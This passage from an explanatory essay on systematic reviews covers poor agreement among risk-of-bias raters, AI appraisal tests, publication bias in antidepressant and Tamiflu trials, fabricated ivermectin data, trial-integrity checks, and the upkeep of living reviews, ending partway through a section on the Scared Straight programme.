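Agreement was even lower when outside reviewers repeated published Cochrane ratings. In *Poor Reliability between Cochrane Reviewers and Blinded External Reviewers*, Armijo-Olivo, Ospina and colleagues (2014) had a panel rerate the risk of bias in 109 physical therapy trials from 17 Cochrane reviews without seeing the original ratings. The weighted kappa between the panel and Cochrane's reviewers for the overall rating was 0.02, almost exactly the level expected by chance. Cochrane's reviewers rated 66 trials as high risk, while the panel rated 31 as high risk and most of the rest as unclear. In a meta-analysis of exercise for hip arthritis, Cochrane's reviewers considered most of the evidence to be at low risk of bias, while the panel considered most of it to be at high risk.

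The comparison was somewhat unfair to Cochrane. The panel had added strict rules, such as accepting sealed envelopes only if they were also opaque and numbered in sequence. Twelve of the 17 reviews didn't clearly state which outcome their ratings applied to, so the two groups may sometimes have rated different outcomes. But readers who rely on published ratings can't always tell which outcome was rated either.

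The designers of RoB 2 hoped that more specific questions would improve agreement. In *The revised Cochrane risk of bias tool for randomized trials (RoB 2)* (Minozzi, Cinquini and colleagues, 2020), four raters applied it to 70 trials, and their overall Fleiss' kappa was 0.16 (95% confidence interval 0.08 to 0.24). They agreed best about randomisation (0.45) and hardly at all about deviations from the intended treatment when assessing the effect of being assigned to it (0.04). Studies of the older tool used different trials, raters and statistics, so these figures don't show whether RoB 2 improved agreement or worsened it. Each rating took 28 minutes on average, so two people rating five outcomes in ten trials would need about 47 hours in total.

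Agreement on ROBINS-I was lower. Five raters who applied it to 31 cohort studies had an overall Fleiss' kappa of 0.06. *Real‐world evaluation of interconsensus agreement of risk of bias tools* compared published reviews that had rated the same studies and found very low kappas for missing data and outcome measurement. It also cites reports that rating a single study can take up to seven hours at first.

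GRADE ratings vary more. *Systems for grading the quality of evidence and the strength of recommendations* describes a 2005 pilot in which 17 people rated the evidence on 12 questions, with kappas ranging from 0 to 0.82. In the three reviews in *From the Trenches*, two experienced raters had an overall kappa of 0.44 for one review and 0.18 for another. They agreed on 58% of ratings in the third, where the researchers couldn't calculate kappa.

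Reviewers agreed poorly about precision in all three reviews (0.18 to 0.21), partly because it was hard to decide how large an effect would matter to patients. They also disagreed about when to use the lowest ratings. Some thought even a single study deserved "low" and kept "very low" for questions with no evidence.

### Training and written rules

Reviewers can agree on more specific rules before they start. Silvia Minozzi, who led the RoB 2 study, later tested this on a review of cannabis for multiple sclerosis, in *Reliability of the revised Cochrane risk-of-bias tool for randomised trials (RoB2)* (Minozzi, Dwan and colleagues, 2022). Four raters first assessed five trials, and their agreement was slightly worse than chance (kappa −0.15). They then discussed their disagreements and wrote instructions for answering RoB 2's questions about this treatment and disease. This took about 40 hours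 in all. Kappa then rose to 0.11 on the same five trials and reached 0.42 on the other 11. The average time per trial fell from 168.5 minutes to 41.

The gain on the first five trials was small, and the other 11 may have been easier to rate. Other evidence also favours training, though. In a comparison of training methods for the older tool, kappas across its items ranged from 0 to 0.38 for pairs of inexperienced raters with minimal training, and from 0.93 to 1 for pairs with intensive training. Jeyaraman, Robson and colleagues found that training and tailored guidance improved overall agreement on ROBINS-I, measured by AC1 (*Impact of training and guidance on the inter-rater and inter-consensus reliability*). However, the reviewers rated the same studies before and after, so practice may explain some of the improvement. For GRADE, Meader, King and colleagues (2014) developed a checklist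 of the information that raters need and tried it on 29 meta-analyses (*A checklist designed to aid consistency and reproducibility of GRADE assessments*).

But reviewers on one team can learn to agree with each other without agreeing with other teams. Armijo-Olivo's panel trained on ten practice trials and met regularly, and its members had an overall weighted kappa of 0.55 with each other, but their kappa with Cochrane's reviewers was only 0.02. *Inter-Rater Agreement in Assessing Risk of Bias in Melanoma Prediction Studies* also argues that each group develops its own standard through discussion. Readers therefore can't infer from high agreement within one review team what another team would have concluded.

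If reviewers write tailored rules after reading some of the trials, as Minozzi's team did, the rules also carry the same risk of selection as eligibility criteria. Putting the rules in the protocol would reduce that risk.

### Can AI do the rating?

An AI model can apply the same rules to every study without fatigue affecting its judgments. *Artificial Intelligence Can Match Domain Experts in Evidence Extraction and Critical Appraisal* (2026) compared four 2025 models with seven experts on 24 papers about whether a virus resembling one found in mice causes breast cancer. Three experts answered questions about each paper, including how reliable it was and which criteria for a cancer-causing microbe it met. At least two of the three gave the same answer to 92% of the multiple-choice questions, but three people guessing among three equally likely answers would do so 78% of the time. Krippendorff's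 alpha, which corrects for chance agreement, was only 0.34.

The researchers considered alpha too sensitive to single answers and devised their own scores. They added each model to the panel as an extra expert and checked whether overall agreement fell. Agreement did not fall with OpenAI's GPT-5 or the smaller GPT-5 Nano, but it did with Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which were more lenient. The experts mostly gave papers 0 to 4 points out of 10 on the criteria, but the two Gemini models gave 8 and 10 to a study that had only compared changes in mouse populations with breast cancer rates.

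Matching experts who often disagree is a modest achievement, and it doesn't show that the ratings are right. The models also missed contradictions within the papers. Of the 13 that a human evaluator had found, GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash each found one, and the other two models found none. When given only the relevant passages, GPT-5 found 12. In the full papers, it also found five that the human had missed, so a person and a model together would have caught more than either alone.

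GPT-5 repeated its usual answer in 92% of repeated runs on two papers. If every review team used the same model, their ratings would probably agree much better than they do now, but they would also share its mistakes. The four models agreed with each other more than the experts did, so using several models might not solve this, and two models are a weaker check than two people working independently.

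### Is an unreliable rating better than none?

With human agreement this low, a sceptic could say that formal ratings make opinions look like measurements. They may also make it easier to dismiss an unwelcome trial, since raters can find fault with almost any study. In Armijo-Olivo's sample, Cochrane's reviewers rated only nine of 108 trials as low risk. Reviewers also don't always use a tool properly. *Assessment of Risk of Bias in Randomized Trials Using RoB 2* cites a check of 208 reviews in which researchers couldn't assess whether 34% of the reviews had followed the RoB 2 guidance, partly because some had used the older tool.

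But reviewers who don't state their judgements may disagree just as much, without readers being able to see it. In 2013, Reem Mustafa and colleagues asked students and members of the GRADE working group to rate the evidence on 16 outcomes, first by general impression and then with GRADE. On a scale where 1 is perfect, agreement between two raters rose from about 0.3 to about 0.7. Other reviewers may gain less, because these raters had just done training exercises and were considering each outcome for a second time, and Mustafa's team included people who had developed GRADE. Still, this is the most direct evidence that explicit ratings can be more consistent than general impressions.

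Explicit ratings also make selection easier to detect, even when raters disagree. Suppose reviewers mark down trial D because the receptionists knew who was getting messages. They must then mark down trial A for the same flaw, or leave an inconsistency that readers can find. Readers can find it only if the reviewers publish their answers and supporting quotations for every trial, not just the final ratings.

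The agreement studies measure how often raters disagree, but not whether they are harsher on trials whose results they dislike. To guard against this bias, reviewers could black out the results before raters judge the methods. They couldn't do this for every domain, because raters judging missing data need to see how many patients each group lost and why.

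## What can a complete search of the literature not repair?

Reviewers could find every published study, follow their protocol and rate each study fairly, and still reach the wrong answer. Investigators leave some trials unpublished, report others selectively and occasionally make up data, and even a perfect search of the journals cannot correct these problems.

### Antidepressant trials on file with the regulator

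To measure what is missing from the journals, researchers need a list of trials compiled before the results were known. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) keeps one for new drugs. A company must register every trial it intends to use in an application, specify the methods in advance, and later submit the results and raw data. For *Selective Publication of Antidepressant Trials and Its Influence on Apparent Efficacy* (2008), Turner, Matthews and colleagues obtained the FDA's reviews of 74 trials of 12 antidepressants, with 12,564 patients in total, and looked for matching journal articles.

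| FDA's verdict | Trials | Published in agreement with the FDA | Published as positive despite the FDA's verdict | Unpublished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive | 38 | 37 | – | 1 |
| Questionable | 12 | 0 | 6 | 6 |
| Negative | 24 | 3 | 5 | 16 |

The FDA considered 51% of the trials positive. In the journals, 48 of the 51 published trials (94%) appeared positive. Eleven of the articles highlighted a favourable result as if it were the main one, although the planned main outcome was not significant. Nine of those articles omitted the planned outcome.

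The average benefit over placebo in the FDA's data was 0.31 standard deviations. It rises to 0.37 when only the published trials are counted, using the FDA's figures, and to 0.41 when the journals' figures are used instead. Unpublished trials therefore account for a little over half of the exaggeration, and selective reporting accounts for the rest. The drugs still beat placebo in the full data, but a reviewer who found every journal article would have overstated the benefit by about a third.

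Turner's team couldn't tell whether companies had withheld the trials or journals had rejected them. Journals can contribute. The textbook chapter *Can you trust the published literature?* describes a 1976 experiment in which the editor Michael Mahoney sent reviewers 75 manuscripts with the same topic and procedure but different results. The reviewers tended to recommend the positive versions and find fault with the methods of the negative ones.

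de Vries, Roest and colleagues (2018), in *The cumulative effect of reporting and citation biases on the apparent efficacy*, added 31 trials of newer antidepressants and followed the results further. Of the 77 published trials, only four had articles stating unambiguously that the drug was no better than placebo. Several others reported a negative result but put a favourable gloss on it. Positive trials also received about three times as many citations as negative ones (92 and 32 on average). A systematic reviewer can correct for the gloss by using the numbers, and for the citations by searching independently. But the reviewer can't recover an unpublished trial or an omitted outcome from the journals.

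Publication of antidepressant trials has since improved. An update by Turner, Cipriani and colleagues (2022), also called *Selective publication of antidepressant trials and its influence on apparent efficacy*, examined 30 trials of four newer drugs. The share of non-positive trials that companies reported openly had risen from 11% to 47%, and the exaggeration of the drugs' efficacy had halved, from 0.10 to 0.05. The exaggeration disappeared when the researchers counted only doses that the FDA had clearly approved. Laws and journal rules requiring registration probably helped, although antidepressant makers were also under unusual scrutiny.

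### Tamiflu: from journal articles to study reports

Governments began stockpiling the flu drug oseltamivir (Tamiflu) in 2004 and 2005, partly because of a 2003 analysis by Kaiser and colleagues. They pooled ten trials sponsored by the manufacturer, Roche, and concluded that the drug reduced hospital admissions by 59%. A 2006 Cochrane review also found that oseltamivir reduced complications such as pneumonia, based mainly on Kaiser's analysis.

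In 2009 a reader pointed out that only two of the ten trials had appeared in journals. *Multisystem failure* (Jefferson and Doshi, 2014) recounts what followed. The Cochrane team asked Kaiser's group for the data, but the group didn't have it and referred the team to Roche. In December 2009 the reviewers announced that they were no longer sure the drug reduced complications. They then spent three and a half years trying to get the clinical study reports, which companies prepare for regulators. These reports can run to thousands of pages and include the protocol and the statistical plan. Roche released 77 of them in 2013.

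The new review, *Neuraminidase inhibitors for preventing and treating influenza in healthy adults and children* (Jefferson, Jones and colleagues, 2014), relied on study reports and regulators' comments instead of journal articles. Oseltamivir shortened adults' symptoms from 7 days to 6.3. The relative risk of hospital admission was 0.92 (95% confidence interval 0.57 to 1.50), which is compatible with a useful benefit but not with Kaiser's 59% reduction. Kaiser's group hadn't reported harms, but the reviewers found that the drug made one extra adult vomit for every 22 treated.

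The study reports also showed that no trial had defined pneumonia. Treated adults had fewer recorded cases, but the reduction was not significant in the five trials that used a more detailed diagnostic form. The reviewers therefore concluded that the trials did not settle whether treatment reduces the risk of pneumonia.

Roche called their methods "often unclear and inappropriate", according to Pulse's *Gold standard review casts further doubt on benefit of antivirals for flu*, and US health officials continued to recommend oseltamivir. *Debate Regarding Oseltamivir Use for Seasonal and Pandemic Influenza* cites observational studies in which severely ill patients who took the drug were less likely to die. Jefferson and Doshi object that many of those studies did not account for the fact that patients who die early have less chance to receive treatment. Neither side can use the trials to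 settle whether the drug reduces deaths, because they recorded only 13 deaths among more than 24,000 participants taking oseltamivir, a similar drug or a placebo.

### What a funnel plot can show

Most reviewers have no access to a regulator's file, so they look for signs of missing studies in the studies they have found. A funnel plot places each study's effect on the horizontal axis and its standard error on the vertical axis, with the largest studies at the top. Small studies vary more by chance, so without bias the points should form a symmetrical, upside-down funnel. If investigators have withheld small studies with poor results, one bottom corner of the funnel will be empty.

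A common test fits a line through the points, weighting each study by 1/SE²:

effect = a + b × SE

If b is far from zero, small studies have systematically different results from large ones. For the four invented trials of text-message reminders, with effects as logarithms of odds ratios, the line is 0.58 − 2.98 × SE. The two small trials found large benefits and the two larger ones found little or none. Small trials with disappointing results may be missing, but the small trials may also have been badly run or have enrolled more forgetful patients, whom reminders help more, and the test can't distinguish these explanations.

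Some analysts also use the line to correct the result, by reading off the effect at a standard error of zero. Four trials are far too few for such a correction. Here it gives an odds ratio of 1.78, which would mean that reminders make people more likely to miss appointments.

The test also misses real bias. In simulations cited in *Publication bias impacts on effect size, statistical power*, its chance of detecting a moderate difference between small and large studies in a medical meta-analysis of ten studies was as low as 21%. *Adjustment for reporting bias in network meta-analysis of antidepressant trials* found no visible asymmetry in the funnel plots of published results for any of the 12 antidepressants, even though the FDA's files prove that trials were missing. A likely reason is that the unpublished trials were about as large as the published ones (medians of 146 and 153 patients).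 Removing negative trials of every size shifts the whole funnel sideways without making it asymmetrical.

### How much the bias varies

Antidepressants may be an unusually bad case. Fanelli, Costas and Ioannidis (2017), in *Meta-assessment of bias in science*, looked for several kinds of bias in 3,042 meta-analyses from all the sciences. In their main sample, differences between small and large studies accounted for about 27% of the variation in results. Whether a study appeared in a journal accounted for 1.2%, and how often it was cited accounted for 0.5%. All three patterns varied widely between meta-analyses, and in some they were reversed.

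The 27% does not measure publication bias, because small studies can differ from large ones for legitimate reasons. The low figures for publication and citation are not very reassuring either. Fanelli and colleagues could compare only studies that a reviewer had already found, so their comparison would miss trials like the 23 unpublished antidepressant trials. Their citation figure shows how well citations predict a study's result, but not how badly a selective reference list misleads readers. Still, the averages suggest that reviewers shouldn't assume the same amount of bias in every field.

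### Ivermectin and false data

Unlike a missing trial, a fabricated one adds false evidence to the pooled estimate. Suppose someone invents a fifth dental trial with an odds ratio of 0.30 and a standard error of 0.20, as precise as the largest real trial. The pooled odds ratio falls from 0.81 (0.61 to 1.07) to 0.58 (0.46 to 0.73), which looks like a clear benefit. A thorough search makes this mistake more likely, because reviewers find the fabricated trial and include it when it meets the eligibility criteria.

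Something similar happened with ivermectin, an antiparasitic drug that many people took for COVID-19. Early in the pandemic, reviewers pooled small trials, some available only as preprints, and several teams reported fewer deaths. Their own risk-of-bias ratings should have made them cautious. According to *Ivermectin under scrutiny*, one team reported a significant reduction in deaths after rating all its studies at high risk, while another pooled ten trials and found no benefit.

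ScienceAlert reported that critics then examined the ivermectin trials themselves and found impossible numbers and inconsistent timelines. One preprint was withdrawn, and another team revised its meta-analysis because it had included fraudulent data. In *Ivermectin for the prevention of COVID-19*, Hill, Mirchandani and colleagues (2022) found only four randomised trials of prevention. They rated one potentially fraudulent and two at high risk of bias, and found no significant effect on confirmed infections.

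The Cochrane reviewers of ivermectin excluded more than 40% of the trials after integrity checks, mostly because they had not been registered in advance. The apparent benefit faded both because suspect studies were removed and because results came in from larger and better trials. *The role of ivermectin in the prevention and treatment of SARS-CoV-2 infection*, a meta-analysis of 40 studies, found a relative risk of death of 0.94 (0.74 to 1.20) for hospital patients, which rules out the large benefit that some early reviewers had reported.

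Five of the critics proposed that reviewers of COVID-19 treatments should normally check the data on individual patients before including a trial. In the excerpts of their letter published by Medical Brief, they acknowledge that this would change "nearly universally accepted practice". A reply, *Meta-analyses based on summary data can provide timely, thorough and reliable evidence* (2022), defended the usual approach. Checking individual data would catch many fake trials, but a strict rule would also exclude honest trials whose investigators can't share their data. A company could then remove an unwelcome trial from the evidence by refusing to share its data.

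### Checking whether a trial is genuine

Risk-of-bias tools are based on the assumption that investigators did what they reported. *INSPECT-SR* (Wilkinson, Heal and colleagues, 2025) provides a separate tool for judging whether that assumption is safe. Its 21 checks fall into four groups, covering retractions and other notices, the conduct of the trial, copied text or images, and the results. Some checks need only arithmetic; for example, if 20 patients each give a whole-number score, the mean must be a multiple of 0.05, so a reported mean of 3.47 is impossible.

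Reviewers using the tool rate each trial as raising no, some or serious concerns. They exclude trials with serious concerns and test whether the review's result depends on trials with some concerns. First-time users took a median of 45 minutes per trial. The tool doesn't diagnose fraud, since an honest mistake can also make a trial unusable.

Reviewers can't simply wait for retractions, which may take years or never come. Wilkinson and colleagues cite a study of 847 systematic reviews that included retracted trials. Removing those trials changed the size of the effect in 16% of the meta-analyses and its direction in just over 8%.

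Known fake articles are still rare in systematic reviews. Tang and Cai (2025), in *Citation Contamination by Paper Mill Articles in Systematic Reviews*, searched 200,000 reviews for retracted articles from paper mills, companies that fabricate manuscripts and sell authorship. They found 299 reviews (0.15%) that had used such articles as evidence. About a third of the citations came after the retraction, when a simple check would have caught the problem. The true share of affected reviews is probably higher, because Tang and Cai could count only articles already exposed as fake. They also didn't test whether the fakes changed any conclusions.

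Stricter checks remove far more trials. Weibel, Meybohm and colleagues (2026), in *Impact of a Research Integrity Assessment (RIA) of Randomized Controlled Trials*, applied another tool to 206 trials of COVID-19 drugs. Only 57 passed, 59 were excluded, 79 were set aside until the investigators answered questions, and 11 weren't randomised. The typical meta-analysis lost 60% of its trials. Its estimate usually became less precise but seldom changed direction, so most of the excluded trials had not misled reviewers as the ivermectin trials had. The most common reason for exclusion was late or missing registration, which breaks an important rule but doesn't show that the data are false.

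### Excluding unwelcome trials

Trust checks give reviewers another respectable reason to drop a trial they dislike. If the dental reviewers exclude trial D because its investigators registered it late, they again find a significant benefit. Assessors in Weibel's study agreed only moderately (kappa 0.5). Two teams reviewing the drug misoprostol used the same checklist but different cut-offs. One set a passing score that it called arbitrary, while the other accepted only trials it rated at low risk.

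INSPECT-SR has no fixed scoring rule, so reviewers have room for judgement, including when they check whether a treatment effect is implausible. Someone convinced that a treatment is useless will find any large benefit implausible. Wilkinson and colleagues recommend that two people independently check every eligible trial before extracting data for the review, and that they publish their reasons. They also advise contacting the trial investigators, but Weibel's team received only 35 replies to 165 queries. Reviewers could reduce the remaining risk of bias by fixing their rules in the protocol and reporting the result with and without the excluded trials.

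## How soon is a systematic review out of date?

Even a team that finds every trial and excludes only the bad ones can't include trials that appear after its last search. If the reviewers of dental reminders searched in March and a large trial came out in April, the review lacks that trial, although nobody chose to leave it out. Anyone who relies on the review three years later sees only part of the evidence, much as they would with selective citation. An old review is also more likely to be too optimistic than too pessimistic, because investigators tend to publish positive results sooner than negative ones and, as Kastrati and colleagues found, early small trials tend to look more favourable than later ones.

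The date of a review's last search is a better guide to its age than its publication date, which readers tend to use. Elliott, Turner and colleagues say in *Living Systematic Reviews* (2014) that more than a year commonly passes between search and publication. A review published in December 2025 from a January 2024 search is less current than one published in November 2024 from a June 2024 search.

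### Signals that a review needs updating

A new trial doesn't always change a review's answer. To learn how quickly answers change, Shojania, Sampson and colleagues (2007) defined two kinds of signal in *Definitions and Criteria for Signals for Updating Systematic Reviews* and looked for them in the evidence that followed 100 published reviews.

To look for quantitative signals, they added new trials to each original meta-analysis. They counted a signal if the result for a primary outcome or for mortality became statistically significant or stopped being so, or if the size of the effect changed by at least half. For example, a treatment that had seemed to cut deaths by 30% might now seem to cut them by 10%. They ignored trivial changes in significance, such as a P-value moving from 0.041 to 0.059.

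For the qualitative signals, they compared a review's wording with that of later meta-analyses, guidelines, textbooks and important trials. They rated conclusions on a five-point scale from "definitely effective" to "definitely ineffective". A one-point move counted as a major change, and a two-point move could invalidate the review's advice. Evidence of serious harm or of a clearly better treatment could also invalidate it.

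A signal doesn't always mean the old estimate was wrong. The four dental trials gave a pooled odds ratio of 0.81 (95% confidence interval 0.61 to 1.07). If a new trial finds an odds ratio of 0.78 with a standard error of 0.15, the pooled result becomes 0.79 (0.65 to 0.97). The benefit is now statistically significant, which counts as a signal, but the estimate has hardly changed.

*How quickly do systematic reviews go out of date?* (Shojania et al., 2007) covers 100 reviews published between 1995 and 2005, all limited to randomised or quasi-randomised trials. Signals that a review needed updating occurred for 57 of them, and the median time from publication to a signal was 5.5 years (95% confidence interval 4.6 to 7.6). For seven reviews, the signal had already occurred by the day of publication.

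| Starting point | Signal within one year | Signal within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Publication | 15% | 23% |
| Last search | 4% | 11% |

The percentages are lower when counted from the search because a review published two years ago may be based on a search done three or more years ago. Much of the early ageing therefore happens while the reviewers are writing and the journal is processing the manuscript.

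Reviews of heart and circulatory disease went out of date 2.7 times as fast as others, and reviews of trials with conflicting results about twice as fast. In *Is a one-size-fits-all '12-month rule' appropriate*, Stokes, Sutcliffe and Thomas (2023) question whether one limit on the age of the last search suits every review, and these differences support their doubt. The team that produced the figures judged the signals that a review was out of date without specialists in each subject, who might have dismissed some signals and noticed others. The team also sampled only high-quality reviews, so the figures may not hold for weaker ones.

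### More trials than reviewers can follow

About 14 trial reports appeared each day in 1979, the year of Archie Cochrane's complaint. By 2010, there were 75 a day, along with 11 systematic reviews (Bastian, Glasziou and Chalmers, 2010, *Seventy-Five Trials and Eleven Systematic Reviews a Day*). Bastian and colleagues call their counts illustrative because no database lists every trial. A later study, which Golob, Leinberger-Jabari and colleagues (2023) cite in *Dead on arrival?*, counted nearly 80 systematic reviews a day.

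Reviewers' capacity is only part of the problem. Cochrane reviews included about 12 trials each on average, so 11 reviews of that size a day could include 132 trials, well above the 75 published daily. Yet only a minority of trials had been included in any systematic review, partly because many reviews covered the same topics.

Trials also wait a long time for a review. Elliott and colleagues describe an analysis of 792 study reports on brain and spinal injuries, in which the median wait between a study's publication and that of a review including it ranged from 2.5 to 6.5 years. In fast-moving fields, a review can miss most of the literature. Wellcome's *Evidence Synthesis Infrastructure Collaborative*, an announcement by the British health research charity, gives the example of a review of the Zika virus that began in May 2016 and covered more than 700 papers. By the time it came out in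 January 2017, another 1,400 papers had appeared. (Nobody reports how many of those would have changed its conclusions.)

*Feasibility and acceptability of living systematic reviews* points out that updating a review can take as much work as starting again. Bastian and colleagues report that Cochrane had been unable to keep even half of its reviews up to date. They blame rising standards as well as rising numbers. Early Cochrane reviews often ran to 10 or 20 pages, while a review by a government health agency could now run to several hundred, sometimes more than all the included trials put together. They suggest that reviewers may have to choose between elaborate reviews of a quarter of the questions that doctors and patients ask and leaner reviews of most of them. The leaner reviews would have fewer safeguards against selection, but an elaborate review that stopped in 2015 would leave out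 the trials of the next ten years.

### Reviews that stay open

Elliott and colleagues proposed a different solution, the living systematic review. Reviewers publish it online, keep searching for new studies and add them as they appear. In effect, a living review is a cumulative meta-analysis carried out as the trials come in.

If the search finds no new studies, the team changes only the search date. If new studies make a negligible difference, an editor can check the update without sending it to outside reviewers. If they substantially change the estimate or the conclusion, the update goes through rapid but full peer review.

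This takes steady work for years, so it makes sense only for some questions. Heron, Buitrago-Garcia and colleagues (2023), in *How to update a living systematic review and keep it alive*, list the usual conditions: the question matters for decisions, new evidence is arriving quickly, and the existing evidence is of low certainty. Questions about COVID-19 treatments met all three. Under the protocol in *Interventions for treatment of COVID-19*, which took effect on 27 April 2020, two people received new search results every week, and a steering committee decided when there was enough new evidence to publish.

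### Testing again after every trial

Frequent updating makes a false positive more likely. Suppose a treatment does nothing, and three equally large trials test it. By chance, their effects divided by their standard errors are 1.2, 1.6 and −0.3. Because the trials are equally large, the pooled figure is the sum of these values divided by the square root of the number of trials. It is statistically significant at the usual 5% level if it is above 1.96 or below −1.96.

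| Analysis after | Pooled figure | P-value |
|---|---|---|
| Trial 1 | 1.2 | 0.23 |
| Trial 2 | (1.2 + 1.6) ÷ √2 = 1.98 | 0.048 |
| Trial 3 | (1.2 + 1.6 − 0.3) ÷ √3 = 1.44 | 0.15 |

A team that waited for all three trials would correctly report no significant benefit, while a living review would have announced one after the second trial. The risk grows with the number of analyses:

| Number of analyses | Chance of at least one false positive |
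|---|---|
| 1 | 5% |
| 2 | 8% |
| 5 | 14% |
| 10 | 19% |
| 20 | 25% |

The chance of at least one false positive here is 19%, rather than the 40% expected from ten unrelated tests, because each analysis reuses the earlier data. Searching every week doesn't itself raise this chance, since the team repeats the test only when it finds a new trial.

One remedy is a stricter threshold. With ten equally spaced analyses, requiring a P-value below about 0.01 each time keeps the overall risk of a false positive at 5%. But reviewers don't know how many trials are coming. In formal sequential methods, they therefore decide in advance what size of benefit they want to detect, which determines how much data they need. Some of these methods use a very strict threshold early on and relax it as data accumulate.

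Elliott and colleagues note that sequential methods are controversial. If a team publicises a result because it has just become significant, the estimate is likely to be too high, as it was after the second trial above. They suggest a Bayesian analysis instead, in which reviewers start with a stated range of plausible effects. This keeps one or two striking early trials from dominating the result. Reviewers should choose that range before they see the trials, or it becomes another way to influence the answer.

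### Living reviews that stopped

The pandemic was the first large test of living reviews. Heron and colleagues found 97 of them on COVID-19 by November 2022, of which only 34 had ever been updated. Seven of the nine from the first half of 2020 had been updated at least once, compared with seven of the 22 from the first half of 2021. None of the teams had clearly stated that its review had ended.

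Heron and colleagues ran one of these reviews, on infection without symptoms. Their first search, in March 2020, returned 89 records, and the one in February 2021 returned 4,213. The core team of seven couldn't keep up, so they recruited 20 volunteers. They also narrowed their eligibility criteria, dropping studies of single families and of hospital patients. They had reasons for this, since hospital patients are more likely to have symptoms, but a living review repeatedly leads its authors to change the rules after seeing the results. Heron and colleagues advise documenting and justifying each change before the next update begins.

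Cochrane's own record was no better. *Cochrane's COVID‐19 Living Systematic Reviews* (De Silva, Turner and McDonald, 2025) examined all 25 of Cochrane's living reviews on COVID-19 in June 2023. Thirteen had never been updated, eight had been updated once, and four had been updated more than once.

De Silva's team compared 16 of the reviews with a list of trials that an Australian guideline group kept up to date. Of 241 trials that seemed to fit the reviews' criteria, 119 were missing from the reviews. All but one of these had appeared after the review teams submitted their latest versions, so poor searching did not explain the gaps. Forty-nine came out while the manuscripts were awaiting publication. Before October 2021, Cochrane published nearly all submissions within three months, but none of the 13 later ones appeared that quickly.

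The six authors De Silva's team interviewed also described lost funding, heavy screening workloads and colleagues returning to their normal jobs. Most thought their conclusions were still right, and some said doctors no longer used the treatments. De Silva and colleagues didn't check whether the missing trials would have changed the results, but authors reported changed conclusions in six of the 12 reviews that did have updates. Teams may, however, have been more willing to update when they expected a change.

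An abandoned living review can mislead readers more than an ordinary one, because the label "living" implies that it is current. Twenty of the 25 Cochrane reviews still carried the label in June 2023, and seven of those had gone more than a year without an update. Only one let readers see studies found since publication.

Hilda Bastian, who was involved in Cochrane from its early years, recalls in *What's Happening When Living Systematic Reviews…Stop?* (Bastian, 2022) that Cochrane's founders meant all its reviews to be living ones, and promised in 1995 to amend them as new evidence and errors came to light. The only large non-commercial project she knows of that has done this for decades is PDQ (Physician Data Query), a set of cancer summaries from the US National Cancer Institute. PDQ grew out of a mandate from Congress, while many of the pandemic reviews depended on temporary grants and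 goodwill.

### New money for shared infrastructure

Funders are now trying to make updating reviews cheaper. Wellcome has committed £45 million over five years to shared data and tools for living reviews, so that separate teams don't each have to extract the same results from the same papers. UKRI, the British government's research funder, announces £11.5 million for METIUS in *AI investment to transform global policy with scientific evidence*. METIUS is led by Queen's University Belfast and combines AI with human reviewers. It began on 1 October 2025, will also run for five years, and covers subjects such as education, crime and climate. Together, UKRI, Wellcome and other funders have committed $126 million.

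In 2026 Wellcome also offered £1.5 million to £1.9 million each for five centres, described in *Establishing infrastructure hubs to power evidence synthesis in low- and middle-income countries*. Shared tools could reduce the screening and data extraction that exhausted the pandemic teams, but they won't shorten editorial delays, and these grants are temporary too.

### Can AI agents find the new trials?

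An AI system that reliably spotted new trials would let reviewers update only the reviews that needed it. *DeepEvidence* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) tested a research agent, an AI system that searches over many steps. The agent searches medical databases broadly, then follows citations from the most promising papers.

The test cases were Cochrane reviews whose conclusions had changed between two versions. Each system received the review's question and eligibility criteria and, where available, the list of studies in the older version. It then proposed up to 30 studies to add. The correct answers were the studies that appeared only in the newer version.

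| System | Reviews with at least one correct study | Average share of the new studies found |
|---|---|---|
| DeepEvidence | 90% | 44% |
| Biomni, a general biomedical agent | 50% | 30% |
| ToolUniverse, a general biomedical agent | 15% | 5% |
| Language model with PubMed search | 10% | 3% |

DeepEvidence would be much more useful for flagging reviews that need attention than for replacing the reviewers' search. Finding one new trial is enough to flag a review, but an update based on 44% of the new studies could be as one-sided as the review it replaced. A system such as otto-SR, which carries out whole updates of Cochrane reviews, needs much higher recall.

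The 90% may also overstate how well the alarm works. The newer versions of the reviews were already public, so unless Wang and colleagues blocked them, an agent could have found one and copied its list of studies. Because every review in the test had new studies to find, the results don't show how often the agent would raise a false alarm about an up-to-date review.

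## Do the methods work outside medicine?

Most of the reviews described so far cover medical treatments, for which reviewers can usually find randomised trials in a few large databases. Governments also need reliable summaries of research on teaching, crime and the environment. Social scientists pioneered meta-analysis in the 1970s, but most organisations dedicated to systematic reviews of social policy were founded after Cochrane.

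### Who reviews social and environmental policy?

In 1992 the sociologist Ann Oakley began building a database of well-designed evaluations in education and social welfare at the University of London. According to the EPPI Centre's *History of systematic reviews*, the project became the EPPI Centre in 1995, when the Department of Health commissioned reviews of health promotion, and it added education in 2000. The Campbell Collaboration, which adapts Cochrane's methods to social policy, launched the same year. The US Department of Education set up the What Works Clearinghouse in 2002 to assess research on teaching, and in 2013 the British government launched a network of What Works centres, each covering a field such as schools or policing. The Collaboration for Environmental Evidence does similar work on conservation and environmental management.

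Most of these bodies still operate in 2026. The Campbell Collaboration has 11 specialist groups and regional centres in Europe, South Asia and China. The Collaboration for Environmental Evidence's April newsletter, *CEEConnections* (2026), marks five years of PROCEED, the group's register of review protocols. The British centre for wellbeing closed in 2024.

In February 2025 the Trump administration cancelled many research contracts, and people familiar with the programmes said the Clearinghouse was among those affected (Education Week, *Educators Reeling as Trump Takes ‘Sledgehammer’ to Education Department Contracts*, 2025). The Institute of Education Sciences, which runs the Clearinghouse, then lost about 90% of its staff to layoffs, according to KVIA. But the Clearinghouse still functions, and it completed 271 new study reviews between October and early February (Education Research Report,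 *What Works Clearinghouse (WWC) new study reviews*, 2026). Each review assesses a single study, so a teacher who looks up one well-rated study of a reading programme won't learn from that review what the other studies found.

### Scared Straight

One of Campbell's early reviews examined Scared Straight, a popular programme that seemed to work. It began in the 1970s, when inmates serving life sentences at a New Jersey prison started giving talks to teenagers who were in trouble or at risk of it. The inmates shouted at the teenagers and told them exaggerated stories of rape and murder, hoping to frighten them away from crime. The programme was cheap (a version in Maryland cost less than a dollar per participant) and gave the inmates a way to do some good.

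*Scared Straight and Other Juvenile Awareness Programs for Preventing Juvenile Delinquency* (Petrosino, Turpin-Petrosino and colleagues, 2013) describes how the prison-visit programme spread. A television documentary reported that 16 of 17 teenagers had stayed out of trouble for three months after their visit. More than 30 places across the United States copied the programme.

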